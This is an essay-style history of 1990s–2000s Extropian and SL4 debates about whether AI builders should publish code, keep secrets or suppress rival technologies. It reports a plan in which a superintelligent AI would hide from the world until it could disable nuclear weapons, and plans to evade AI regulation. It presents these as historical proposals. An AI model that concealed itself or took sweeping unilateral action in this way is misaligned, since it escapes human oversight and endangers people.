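# Secrecy and Openness in Early Singularity-Community Debates about Building AI

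## The communities, their mailing lists and the terms of the argument

In the 1990s and early 2000s a few hundred people, most of whom knew one another only through email, argued about how to build a machine more intelligent than any human. They were transhumanists, people who believe that technology can and should take humanity beyond its biological limits, and most of them hoped to see such a machine in their lifetimes. They disagreed about how much its builders should tell everyone else. Some wanted the builders to publish the code. Others wanted a small, trusted team to keep the code to itself, and a few doubted whether anyone should discuss the dangers in public at all. Several participants later founded or advised research organisations that faced the same choices with working AI systems.

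### The lists and the institute

The Extropians list was the oldest of the forums. Its name comes from "extropy", a word that the philosopher Max More used for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth. More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, printed fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. By then the community had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the movement. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalled that the founders were two graduate students with no money. The institute opened its email list in 1991, according to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), and closed in 2006, though the list outlived it.

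Only members and paying subscribers could join the list at first, and the early correspondents mostly knew each other in person, as Burch (1998) recalled in *META*, a notice to subscribers from one of the institute's directors. The fee ended around 1995, a little over three years before Burch wrote, and strangers joined. Traffic varied. The list's statistics, which Wilson (1994) forwarded to another mailing list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, show 24 messages from 21 people during a quiet spell between 23 May and 3 June 1994. The later public archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post that introduces a search tool for the archive. That averages about 45 messages a day.

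Far fewer people were active in the discussion of machine intelligence. In September 1998 list members debated the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the word "singularity", and Vinge joined in. The fifteen selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) come from eight writers, including the cryptographer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who turned nineteen that month. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also took part in the list.

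Yudkowsky set up SL4, a smaller mailing list for people who found the Extropians' discussions too elementary. The letters stand for "shock level four", the highest level on a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. SL4 was running by March 2000. In a February 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, so moderators could end a thread that repeated earlier discussions. According to SL4's own description, its chat room usually held a dozen people or a few more.

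The Singularity Institute came out of the same circle. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how institutes like theirs had found their first funders and volunteers, adding that readers could guess why he wanted to know. In July 2000, he and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute as a non-profit to build the machine. It later turned to safety research, and in 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

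LessWrong, the last of the four forums, opened in February 2009. Yudkowsky started it as an offshoot of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he and Hanson had both written for, and within about two years it was perhaps a thousand times as busy as SL4, which had almost fallen silent. The forums' memberships overlapped heavily. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written to the Extropians and to SL4, told readers of his own philosophy list that many people at the Singularity Institute had followed the list for years, and that he now had most of his discussions on LessWrong. People could therefore carry their positions on secrecy from one forum to the next, so it is hard to treat agreement between the forums as independent confirmation.

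### Singularity, seed AI, hard takeoff and Friendly AI

Vinge originally described the Singularity through a difficulty he had as a novelist. When he extrapolated technology forward and imagined minds greater than his own, he could no longer say what they would do. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a statement of what the advocates had in common, kept this picture but defined the Singularity by its cause, the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. To be a "Singularitarian", a person had to work to bring that about, not just believe it was likely.

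The favoured route was a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a person but can redesign itself to become more capable. A 2000 news item on the site of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, described it as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The closest thing to an example was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko consisted of rules of thumb, each a small piece of code, and some rules altered others. Many alterations crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and continued. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) counted Eurisko as a first attempt at a seed AI but noted that it had no general intelligence.

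If each improvement makes a program better at finding the next one, its progress may accelerate. In the extreme case, called a hard takeoff, the program goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before others have time to respond. Yudkowsky's glossary gives the duration as "days or hours". He thought AIs of about human level would exist only briefly in a hard takeoff, if at all. The idea was an inference from the speed of transistors and the logic of self-improvement, and members who accepted the Singularity could still reject a hard takeoff.

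Friendly AI was the early name for an AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI would hold its goals as probable guesses about what "Friendliness" is and treat its programmers' statements as evidence, rather than work from a complete list of good goals. This would give it a reason to welcome correction, which an AI certain of its goals would have a reason to resist. Outsiders might help check whether such a design would work, but a paper or program detailed enough for them to check could also help a careless rival build a seed AI without the safeguards.

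### Why openness came naturally

The Extropians distrusted authority, and later versions of More's principles listed an "open society" among the movement's aims. A CryptoCoinsNews article on Bitcoin's Extropian roots quotes their warning that suppressing even bad ideas is dangerous. Miller, Tribble and colleagues (1994) made the fullest argument for this attitude in *The Open Society and Its Media*, published in *Extropy*. They described Xanadu, a long-delayed system for linked electronic documents, and explained why a society needs one. They started from the philosopher Karl Popper's evolutionary account of knowledge, in which people vary ideas by conjecture, copy them by publication and remove the bad ones by criticism, so errors survive where nobody may criticise in public.

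Most of the essay is about the tools that criticism needs. Xanadu's links ran in both directions, so a reader of a claim could find the attack on it. A critic could attach a link to a single sentence without the author's permission. Miller and colleagues argued that with one-way citations, students mostly meet a rival school through passages their own school has already refuted, and they grow more certain the more they read. Two-way links would also let a reader see that an objection had gone years without a good answer.

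Xanadu nevertheless had permissions that let an author limit a document to chosen readers. Openness in this sense meant that anyone who could read a claim could also find the best criticism of it, which was compatible with keeping documents private. The essay therefore counts against a team that shields its reasoning from critics, but does not imply that the team must release everything it writes.

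The second source of ideas was open-source development, in which programmers publish a program's code so that anyone may read, use and change it. Eric Raymond, a programmer and essayist, gave the practice its best-known defence in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), where he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He reasoned that people test a program in different ways and know different things, so a fault that baffles its author will be obvious to somebody, and one person can find the fault while another fixes it. His evidence was the Linux operating system and an email program of his own. Users could run these programs, see them crash and repair them. A hard takeoff might not allow a second release. In that case, finding errors early would be more valuable, but developers could not rely on fixing them later.

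The two communities overlapped. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, proposed the phrase "open source" in 1998. When Yudkowsky listed suitable topics for a new mailing list in 1999, one of his sample announcements was for an open-source nanotechnology design program. His *Plan to Singularity* proposed an open-source AI, which was an unsurprising idea in that setting.

### Bombs, nanotechnology and the case for keeping quiet

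Miller and Raymond said little about what an enemy might do with published work. That worry came from nuclear history. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold measurements relevant to a nuclear chain reaction, but a group in Paris published anyway. The United States then kept secret the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, although the discovery of fission that made it possible had already been published.

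In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued against banning dangerous technologies, writing that if the democracies had declined to develop nuclear weapons, they might have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. In the same passage, he fully supported stopping the *spread* of such weapons. He was writing about nanotechnology and drew no conclusion about publishing AI code, but someone who applied both points to AI would have a reason to build a powerful system and a reason not to distribute copies of it.

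These writers used "nanotechnology" to mean building objects atom by atom, perhaps with machines that could copy themselves. K. Eric Drexler had described its promise and dangers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Yudkowsky thought accidental runaway copying would be fairly easy to prevent. He feared deliberate weapons much more, and expected the technology to bring a very short, planetwide war. In *Creating Friendly AI* he called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI, since a friendly superintelligence that arrived first might prevent the war. A deadline makes delay harmful, which is a reason not to share the work with rivals who might misuse it, but equally a reason to accept help from volunteers who might speed it up.

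The same fear had led Miller to favour openness. He wrote that he rejoined Xanadu in 1988 largely because nanotechnology frightened him, and because "none of us individually is clever enough" to solve the problems it would bring. At the time, he thought better public argument was the only hope. Fear of a catastrophe could therefore support either openness or secrecy, depending on whether one expected the catastrophe to come from mistakes that critics could catch or from people who would use what they read.

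In March 2000 an SL4 subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* report on Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who was about to warn in *Wired* that new technologies might bring about something like human extinction. Joy compared his warning to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and thought the new danger was worse because individuals could build what once only a state could. Greg A (2000), the head of a small software company, replied on the list that people should spread automation while restraining its growth enough to keep their "essential humanity", but he did not say who would restrain it.

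### Four things a project can keep secret

Arguments about "openness" were often confused because the word covered several things. A project can conceal its existence and aims, its theory, its code or its progress, and a decision about one does not settle the others.

Suppose eight programmers form a project named Lantern to build a seed AI. They announce it on a website, name their donors and explain what they want the machine to do, so the project's existence and aims are public. They publish papers on how the program represents its goals, and critics find two mistakes. They keep the code on machines in a locked room, because anyone with a copy could run it with different goals. They also keep test results secret, because if the program began to improve itself quickly, the news might push a rival into dropping its precautions.

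Lantern is open on the first two counts and closed on the others. An army laboratory might do the reverse, hiding its existence while running code downloaded from a public site. Withholding different things also hurts different people. A critic with Lantern's papers can find a flaw in the theory but not a bug in the program that implements it, and a government that knows Lantern's aims but not its progress cannot tell when to prepare. Transparency, in the sense of letting outsiders see what a project intends, does and risks, may therefore require progress reports and inspections but not the release of code.

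Eurisko was a real case in which the theory was easier to obtain than the code. By 2001 Yudkowsky had obtained Lenat's original papers and could explain from them how the program altered its own rules, but he had never managed to find its source code.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | *Extropy* prints the essay on open media by Miller and colleagues |
| July 1996 | Extropians posts begin to appear in a public archive |
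| 1997 | Raymond presents *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* |
| April 1999 | Yudkowsky opens a restricted list for Singularitarians |
| 2000 | Joy's warning appears; Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute; Yudkowsky gives up the plan for open-source AI |
| June 2001 | The institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* |
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2011 | Bostrom publishes his paper on information hazards, the risks of spreading true information |
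| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches with a promise to share its research |
| 2017 | Bostrom publishes an analysis of openness in AI development |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces that it will keep most new research private by default |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing possible misuse |

### What the archives hold and what they miss

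The public record of the Extropians starts late. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, told subscribers in July 1996 that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in the archive. Only fragments, such as the 1994 statistics, survive from the earlier years of paid membership. There is also a gap of about a year and a half between the end of the old archive and the start of the successor list's archive. Within those limits the record is unusually good. It preserves dated messages and their replies, so a reader can see who held a view before it became respectable and who objected at the time.

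Members also kept creating private lists. In 1998 the Extropy Institute announced, in a notice also headed *META*, that it would split its list into an open half and a members' half for discussing ideas in depth and planning strategy. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, set stricter terms for the restricted list of 1999. He would approve each member personally, and he asked everyone to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential. Members could raise any subject too sensitive for public discussion, whatever the other rules on topics. Four days later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, suggested sending the Extropians a weekly summary with names and proprietary ideas removed. He turned away the merely curious because, he said, their presence would make others less willing to share proprietary ideas.

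The reasons he gave were mostly commercial and personal. Members might want to discuss a business idea without giving it away, or mention their incomes. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he was hiding a dangerous discovery. But people could use the list, or private email, to discuss subjects they thought too risky to raise openly, so the public archives probably under-represent the case for silence. Yudkowsky ended both messages with his standing disclaimer: "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

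## Whether to suppress a dangerous technology and whether to tell the public

People who think a technology is dangerous can try to stop anyone from developing it, accept that somebody will develop it and try to keep it from spreading, or avoid talking about it. The list members often treated these as a single choice, but someone who opposed bans might still prefer that the public not hear about AI, and someone who wanted to slow AI down might welcome secret projects. The choices also interfere with each other, since a public campaign for a ban advertises the technology to everyone who might want it.

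### Den Otter and Yudkowsky in September 1999

The argument began when Edwin Evans asked on the Extropians list whether anyone would really object if governments banned nanotechnology's building machines, or even the sale of the atomic-scale microscopes that researchers needed. He argued that development took money and organisation, so a ban in Japan and a few other countries might postpone a catastrophe. *Principle of Nonsuppression* (Yudkowsky, 1999) answered by quoting a website for "Transtopians", whose author called conscious AI one of the biggest liabilities and wanted people to monitor the research and curb it if necessary. Yudkowsky correctly guessed that the author was den Otter, who regularly opposed him on the list.

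Yudkowsky saw two dangers in suppressing technologies. Factions that feared different technologies might sabotage each other until runaway nanotechnology or an insane superintelligence killed them all. A ban could also push the work beyond its reach, so that Iraq rather than the United States got nanotechnology, or an AI project had to run in secret without "public supervision and error correction". He suggested "Nonsuppression" as a principle for Singularitarians but said he was still evaluating it.

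Den Otter replied within hours that curbing AI need not involve a government ban, which the US military would ignore anyway. He said that frightening the public and the government would probably make projects tighten their security, which was good because it "would buy us some time". Yudkowsky asked, "Buy *who* some time?" Den Otter answered the next day that he meant all of mankind.

Yudkowsky had reason to ask. In March den Otter had written that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until able to "transcend" in person. Den Otter proposed a wealthy group whose members would upload, or transfer their minds into computers, at the same moment, because none could trust another to go first. Delaying the Singularity would give this group time to prepare.

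Both men expected fear to make AI projects more secretive, but they disagreed about whether that was bad. Tighter security makes copying harder, which should slow the field and reduce the danger if it comes mainly from the number of groups at work. But security may not slow the secretive team itself, and it shuts out outsiders who might have noticed a fatal mistake. Neither man offered evidence about the size of either effect. They also had different kinds of secrecy in mind. A guarded military laboratory still answers to a government that knows it exists, whereas a project evading a ban has to hide from everyone who could supervise it.

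Den Otter made a better argument using nuclear weapons. Governments had limited their spread, and den Otter thought that otherwise "we probably wouldn't be here right now". Yudkowsky conceded part of the point. He now said that suppressing the *creation* of a technology only did damage, but that he was fully in favour of suppressing its *proliferation*. He even said that if the nanotechnology company Zyvex succeeded, it should immediately conquer the world to stop anyone else from getting the technology, as the first nuclear power should have done.

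Den Otter thought an attack on the Soviet Union after 1945 would have led to nuclear war, and that the United States, if it had won, would have become a nasty dictatorship. He thought AI and nanotechnology were much harder to contain than bombs, so the best way to prevent their spread was to delay their development for as long as possible. Another subscriber called both men "control freaks" who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from bad guys. Yudkowsky replied, "That's pretty much the idea," but added that he wanted AI, which would make global surveillance unnecessary.

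Robert Bradbury, another list member, argued that the nuclear precedent might not apply because uranium mines, separation plants and rockets are large, expensive and easy to see, while biotechnology and nanotechnology need less space, material and money every year. He had heard of scientists in Moscow who built an atomic force microscope during Russia's financial collapse, and he thought "basement" operations highly probable. This weakens both den Otter's case for holding a technology back and Yudkowsky's compromise, because basements to which a technology has spread would be as hard to find as those where people develop it.

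Den Otter's method was to talk individual scientists out of dangerous research. Den Otter wrote that many who built the atomic bomb regretted it afterwards, and that with AI there might be no "afterwards". Den Otter thought a few people would resist even "psychological warfare" and might need something more drastic, but described this only in jokes. Six months later den Otter had given up much of this. Yudkowsky (2000) quotes a message in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* in which den Otter called stopping progress neither possible nor desirable, but still expected advanced technology to kill everyone sooner or later.

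### Four arguments for Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky's tentative suggestion became one of *The Singularitarian Principles*. He defined suppression there as coercion, or any other attempt to crush the competition "rather than convert it". He allowed people to fight back against a project that deliberately moved against them. Under this definition, den Otter could go on trying to persuade scientists to stop. The principle did not require anyone to publish, so a project could keep its code, results and even its existence secret without suppressing anything.

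He gave four reasons. The practical one was that if the western democracies slowed nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. Vinge had made much the same argument in 1993, in a passage that *A path to human autonomy* quotes, saying that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This argument depends on whether others can do the work. Yudkowsky's example, the wartime atomic bomb, supports it less than it seems to, because Germany never came close to building one. The Allies learned this only late in the war, so fear of a rival was a sensible reason to start the Manhattan Project. But the project continued after Germany surrendered, which shows that a race can go on after the rival that justified it is defeated.

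Yudkowsky's next reason was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both do it. He supposed that for every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, somebody else loved nanotechnology and feared AI. The two camps would do better to leave each other alone, he argued, because if each tried to ban the other's technology, both would fail and less thoughtful organisations would build everything.

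A truce of this kind works only if both sides prefer it to fighting, and den Otter did not. In September, den Otter had written that sabotage would probably get everyone killed, "but so would letting you do your AI thing". Someone who believes that gains nothing by tolerating the other side. The truce would also bind only transhumanists, who controlled very little of the world's research.

The third reason was that fear of technology spreads. Yudkowsky compared a campaign against nanotechnology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He argued that any politician who looked into the subject would soon find out about AI and brain-computer interfaces, and would regulate those too. This is hard to reconcile with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If attacking a rival's technology brings regulation down on one's own, the attacker loses even when the rival does nothing, so there was never any temptation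 to attack. The forecast was half right. Joy soon put genetics, nanotechnology and robotics into a single warning, as Yudkowsky had feared somebody would. But the US Congress passed no comprehensive ban, and in 2003 it passed an act to fund nanotechnology research.

Yudkowsky's last reason was ethical. He argued that people deceive themselves so often about the good their plans will do that they need rules against using bad means. He said he could not presume to know better than the people developing "dangerous" technologies, and that AI hardware might depend on nanotechnology. In November 1999, he told the Extropians that whenever he had imagined "meddling" and could check the outcome, the meddling would have gone wrong. At the time, he was looking into an encrypted mailing list and assuring them that they need not find silence about it ominous.

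That is a good reason to distrust one's own use of force. But Yudkowsky applied the doubt only to stopping other people's work, and someone who cannot judge that work reliably may also be unable to judge whether to begin his own. Yudkowsky also kept his exception for proliferation, which states usually prevent by force. The exception would give the most freedom to whoever first obtained the technology, and that person's self-deception could do the most harm.

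### Joy's relinquishment and the replies

Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) urged humanity to "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", an approach Yudkowsky had ruled out. The novelist Samuel Butler had already recommended giving up machine technology in 1863, according to a history of such worries by Muehlhauser (2012).

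Joy settled on relinquishment after rejecting the alternatives. He argued that settling other planets would leave most people behind, and that the dangers might follow those who went. A defensive shield of the kind Drexler had proposed against runaway nanotechnology might itself attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Governments had mostly built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these technologies, and ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied".

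Joy complained that public discussion had been inadequate because "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". His plan also required commercial firms to become more transparent, so that inspectors could tell forbidden research from legitimate research, with new protection for the firms' intellectual property. Scientists would swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that this would require verification on an unprecedented scale and that people would lose some privacy.

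Joy's model was the US decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons were very hard to invent but easy to copy, so the country was safer if nobody invented them. The 1972 treaty that followed is a more mixed precedent. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Stopping arguably did not make the United States less safe, which supports Joy's position. But the banned work had continued where no outsider could correct it, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

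Max More answered Joy in May, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero", because six billion people would not all give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the power with the hateful and the authoritarian. He concluded that open societies should speed up and work on defences. His argument is good when applied to weapons but weaker when applied to accidents, because giving a well-meaning team a head start protects nobody if the danger is that the team loses control of its machine.

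More also disagreed with Joy about values, a dispute that evidence about verification could not settle. He argued that Joy's policy would prolong the "serial extinction" of people dying every day from ageing and disease. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, he wrote, it might not be the most ethical choice for someone who valued knowledge and progress. He also objected to the publicity, and thought a man of Joy's standing should have read the earlier work before "scaring a public already unreasonably afraid" of some technologies.

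Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose conversation had first alarmed Joy, took a position between them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but argued that abandoning a whole field would push it underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline that engineers not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another design would require each machine to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. More accepted such rules but pointed out that careless or malicious developers would ignore them.

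Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. Programmers had built defences against them, and he estimated the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything deadly. But virus defences improved because defenders could study one attack before the next arrived, and a hard takeoff might leave nobody able to learn from the first failure.

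### Eugene Leitl and Brian Atkins in October 2000

By the autumn the argument had a specific target, the newly founded Singularity Institute. Eugene Leitl, an Extropian who worked on molecular electronics, wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat of Armageddon. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was sure he knew better than the people inside. He argued that voting and laws make sense for people who must keep living together, but that building the first superintelligence would be a single engineering decision, and the best option was to trust the engineers who made it. In a follow-up he admitted that he was not enthusiastic about trusting the competence of whoever got there first, but he thought coercion would only make things worse.

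Yudkowsky also objected that, under Leitl's rule, anyone could kill anyone whose technology they disliked. Leitl replied that he meant only threats to the whole species, which excluded genetically modified crops, and that the attacker should get second, third and fourth opinions before acting. He said that mistakes would still happen, but that declining to act was also a decision. Hal Finney thought Leitl was assuming too much. Finney said that before killing anyone, Leitl would need to believe that the project could produce an AI, that the AI would not get stuck while improving itself, that it would want to wipe out humanity, and that it would succeed.

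Atkins, the institute's director, thought the debate was pointless. He wrote on 2 October that there were no "Turing Police" to stop AI research and that he saw none developing. Leitl answered, "Perhaps there should be one." He said the logic of the discussion had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold", but he did not plan to campaign for it because he expected no relevant threat for two or three decades. He asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reassess whether they would end up with the machine they intended, especially if they bred programs by trial and selection. Atkins said they did not plan to use that method.

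When Atkins pressed for realistic proposals for the next twenty years at most, Leitl proposed a more moderate policy. He said enforcement would be "nasty" and could not catch everything, but it might reduce the number of dangerous projects during the riskiest period. If pushed too far, it would provoke rebellion. He thought governments should leave AI alone until it came close to being dangerous, and that professionals should regulate themselves until then. Atkins wondered how any government could watch every line of code every hacker typed. Leitl replied that intelligence also needs hardware, and that below a certain amount of computing power even perfect software would not exceed human ability. Authorities might therefore not need to read the code, although he warned that all the computers on the internet together already had enough power.

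Finney doubted Atkins's timetable. He expected AI to improve slowly and to go on sale at each stage, so people would know about it long before it passed human level. If they then feared it more than they wanted it, they might well create the Turing Police. When Atkins's twenty years ran out in 2020, the world had neither superhuman AI nor a police force to prevent it. Atkins had correctly predicted that nobody would police AI in that period, but he had used that prediction to dismiss the question of whether AI should be policed.

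Yudkowsky noticed that the molecular circuits Leitl wanted for uploading minds could also run the AI Leitl feared. Leitl compared the circuits to genetic engineering, which can treat a child's leukaemia or produce a weapon, and proposed that he and Yudkowsky agree to disagree. They were still arguing in April 2001.

### What to tell the public, and whom to tell first

People who opposed suppression still had to decide how much publicity they wanted. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document that also proposed open-source AI, Yudkowsky (2000) wanted to win active supporters without creating opponents. He wanted to give Internet millionaires and programmers the full idea of the Singularity, and to give science-fiction fans and *Wired* readers a version that made them feel it belonged to them. He worried about how nearly everyone else would react, including politicians, television reporters,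 Greenpeace, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs.

On the easiest path, politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the subject, and the suppliers of supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when the final program ran. Four months earlier, he had objected to den Otter that suppression would deprive AI projects of public supervision. That objection is hard to reconcile with his preferred plan, which depended on most of the public not paying attention.

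Yudkowsky doubted that advocates could keep the Singularity quiet, because he believed the idea was so powerful that "if we don't spread it, someone else will". He concluded that the ethical question of leaving ordinary people out was largely moot, since they would hear about it eventually. Introductory pages might soften the message, but he saw no point in toning down the advanced ones, because he expected opponents to accuse the Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever they admitted. He argued that advocates should publish their own version before hostile ones appeared.

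The argument shows at most that silence will not last. People who hear about a plan only after it is finished have lost the chance to object, even if they were always going to find out. How much a few years of quiet is worth also depends on how fast AI is likely to advance, as Anders Sandberg argued in his analysis of when to stay quiet.

Yudkowsky did not apply the argument to Flare, a programming language he was designing. He withheld details of it because somebody might release a crippled version first and spoil its effect. He was less guarded about his AI designs, even though the resulting machine could be dangerous, because he assumed that anyone clever enough to implement them without his help would also be clever enough to make their own strategic decisions.

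He advised more secrecy in dealing with opposition. He said supporters should be ready to fight or evade regulation of AI, keep copies of their work in several countries and, if necessary, move the project to Australia or China. If AI were banned completely, programmers could submit encrypted code anonymously and "go underground". He had already dropped a plan to run the final program across the internet, partly because it would attract regulators and protesters. He mentioned that a few plausible laws could seriously hamper the project but declined to name them, presumably to avoid giving legislators ideas. The prediction that bans drive AI into hiding therefore partly described what he himself would do.

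Yudkowsky based a simpler rule about what to tell whom on the scale of "future shock levels", from which SL4 took its name. Level 0 covers everyday technology, and level 1 covers the frontier as *Wired* reported it. Level 2 includes medical immortality and interplanetary travel, level 3 includes nanotechnology, human-level AI and uploading, and level 4 includes the Singularity. Yudkowsky advised against introducing people to ideas more than one level above their own. Somebody still uneasy about virtual reality might cope with a conversation about medical immortality, but not one about uploading.

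The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* called the scale, or one very like it, "a key tool of memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas to make them spread. It suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale and make level 4 friendlier to newcomers. Yudkowsky explained on the Extropians list that a level was meant to measure what people could take in stride, not what they knew, though most readers used it to measure what fascinated them.

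The rule was a way to keep people from panicking or dismissing the speaker as a crank, and it had little to do with whether the information was dangerous. An advocate following it could explain seed AI in detail to a reckless programmer who found the idea exciting, while telling a cautious politician almost nothing. People's comfort with these ideas also didn't show who would become an ally, since Den Otter was entirely comfortable with level 4 ideas and still wanted to hold AI back.

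## The plan for open-source AI and why it was dropped in 2000

Before Yudkowsky argued for a closed team, he planned to give the code away. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, he proposed that volunteers and companies around the world help a small non-profit build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. By September 2000 he had given up the open-source part. The reasons he gave at the time were mostly unrelated to the danger of publishing AI designs, which his circle later became known for warning about.

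### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky based the target dates on a race between AI and nanotechnology. He estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by about 2010 and AI would arrive in 2020. AI would therefore have to arrive about ten years sooner to come before the war he feared. He doubted that any single project could move that fast, so he wanted a whole industry to build AI, the way an industry had built the World Wide Web.

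He worked the plan out backwards from its goal, a seed AI, which he had described in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, published in 1998. In April 1999 he saw how some of his ideas for a programming language might lead to one. The language, Flare, would store programs and their data in XML, a text format that lets anyone attach labelled notes to an item without breaking what is already there. A Flare program could therefore include information about what its parts were for, which other programs could read and add to.

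The other component was Aicore, a general framework for reasoning. Programmers would add a module to it for each subject. A module for cash flow, for instance, would represent payments and accounts, detect simple facts about them and connect those facts to a company's goals, while Aicore supplied the planning and prediction. Yudkowsky wanted the first version of Aicore to be at least as good as Eurisko at examining and improving itself.

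Aicore would help programmers find bugs and maintain their code. He did not want to sell it as a replacement for human experts, a promise he called a "minefield". By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would give companies a reason to adopt Aicore. They would then improve it for their own profit, and their computers would pool whatever tricks the AIs had learned. Eventually an AI that understood Flare would learn to translate between Flare and any other code, including the machine code it ran on. It could then rewrite every part of itself. A last research project, Elisson, would turn the result into a seed AI.

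Yudkowsky hoped to release the first version of Flare within a year and to have an AI that did something impressive in two or three. He expected few users before the fourth year, which left six years for everything else. He thought two full-time programmers could start with about $100,000, as long as $300,000 was available to keep them going for three years.

Under the plan, the theory and the code would be public, but the project would conceal its progress near the end, when everyone else had most reason to know about it. When Elisson seemed ready, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer and run Elisson on it. If Elisson became superintelligent, its makers would help it hide until it had built enough nanotechnology to disable nuclear weapons.

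Public code also meant that somebody else with a large computer could run Elisson first, or run it with different goals. Yudkowsky's precautions were meant for a different problem, that an AI people were using for ordinary work might begin to improve itself without limit. In case that happened, he wanted the second version of Aicore to include a simple set of interim goals, and the third a nearly complete set. The goals might help in such an accident, but anyone who could edit the code could remove them.

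### Why he wanted the code open

Most of Yudkowsky's case for openness concerned labour. He expected a mind to need a huge amount of original programming, and thought a project working alone would spend all its money on a few algorithms and some rudimentary tools. A closed project would have to pay a programmer to carry out each new idea, whereas a sufficiently brilliant idea in an open project would attract volunteer programmers. Volunteers would also do much of the testing and debugging, and some would think of better designs, as Raymond had said the users of open-source programs often do.

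Yudkowsky also thought open-source development would be faster. He expected venture capitalists to insist on owning the architecture, which would give the project ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. By the time such a company had gone public and could start on the real work, he wrote, the planet would probably "have fried". He also expected free copies to spread faster than paid ones, and every new user to have a motive to write modules.

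These arguments concern how to get a program written. Yudkowsky did not claim that people had a right to inspect a machine that would change their lives, so once he thought he could manage without outside contributors, he had little reason left to publish.

### Direction without control

In an open-source project, anyone who dislikes the leaders' decisions can copy the code and start a rival version (a fork). Yudkowsky expected that if the institute tried to force its preferences on contributors, they would leave with the code. He wanted to steer the project by doing the best technical work and by having committed Singularitarians as the leading programmers, partly so that nobody would get "cold feet" before the final run. But he insisted that Singularitarians should win arguments about the software only when they were right. He also wanted Flare to be modular enough that if a company tried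 to take control of the language by adding its own features, the institute could absorb them as an optional extra.

Patents worried him more. If a company patented an algorithm that any mind needed, he expected the nanotechnological war to arrive before the twenty-year American patent ran out. He proposed a licence he called "patentleft", modelled on copyleft, in which an author uses the copyright to a program to require that modified versions also remain free.

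If a company wrote a vision module for Aicore and patented a new image-processing algorithm in it, patentleft would apply. The company would already have given every open-source project permission to use the algorithm by building on Aicore. It could still sell the module. It could even keep the algorithm secret by distributing only compiled code, which is hard for people to read, as long as it let Aicore's programmers reinvent the method.

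Patentleft could bind only people who built on Aicore, so it offered no protection against patents held by anyone else. Yudkowsky's cruder plan for those was to have anonymous programmers overseas write any module that infringed such a patent. The installer would download the module and check that the institute had approved that version. He admitted that users might still be liable and that some large companies would be too nervous to take part.

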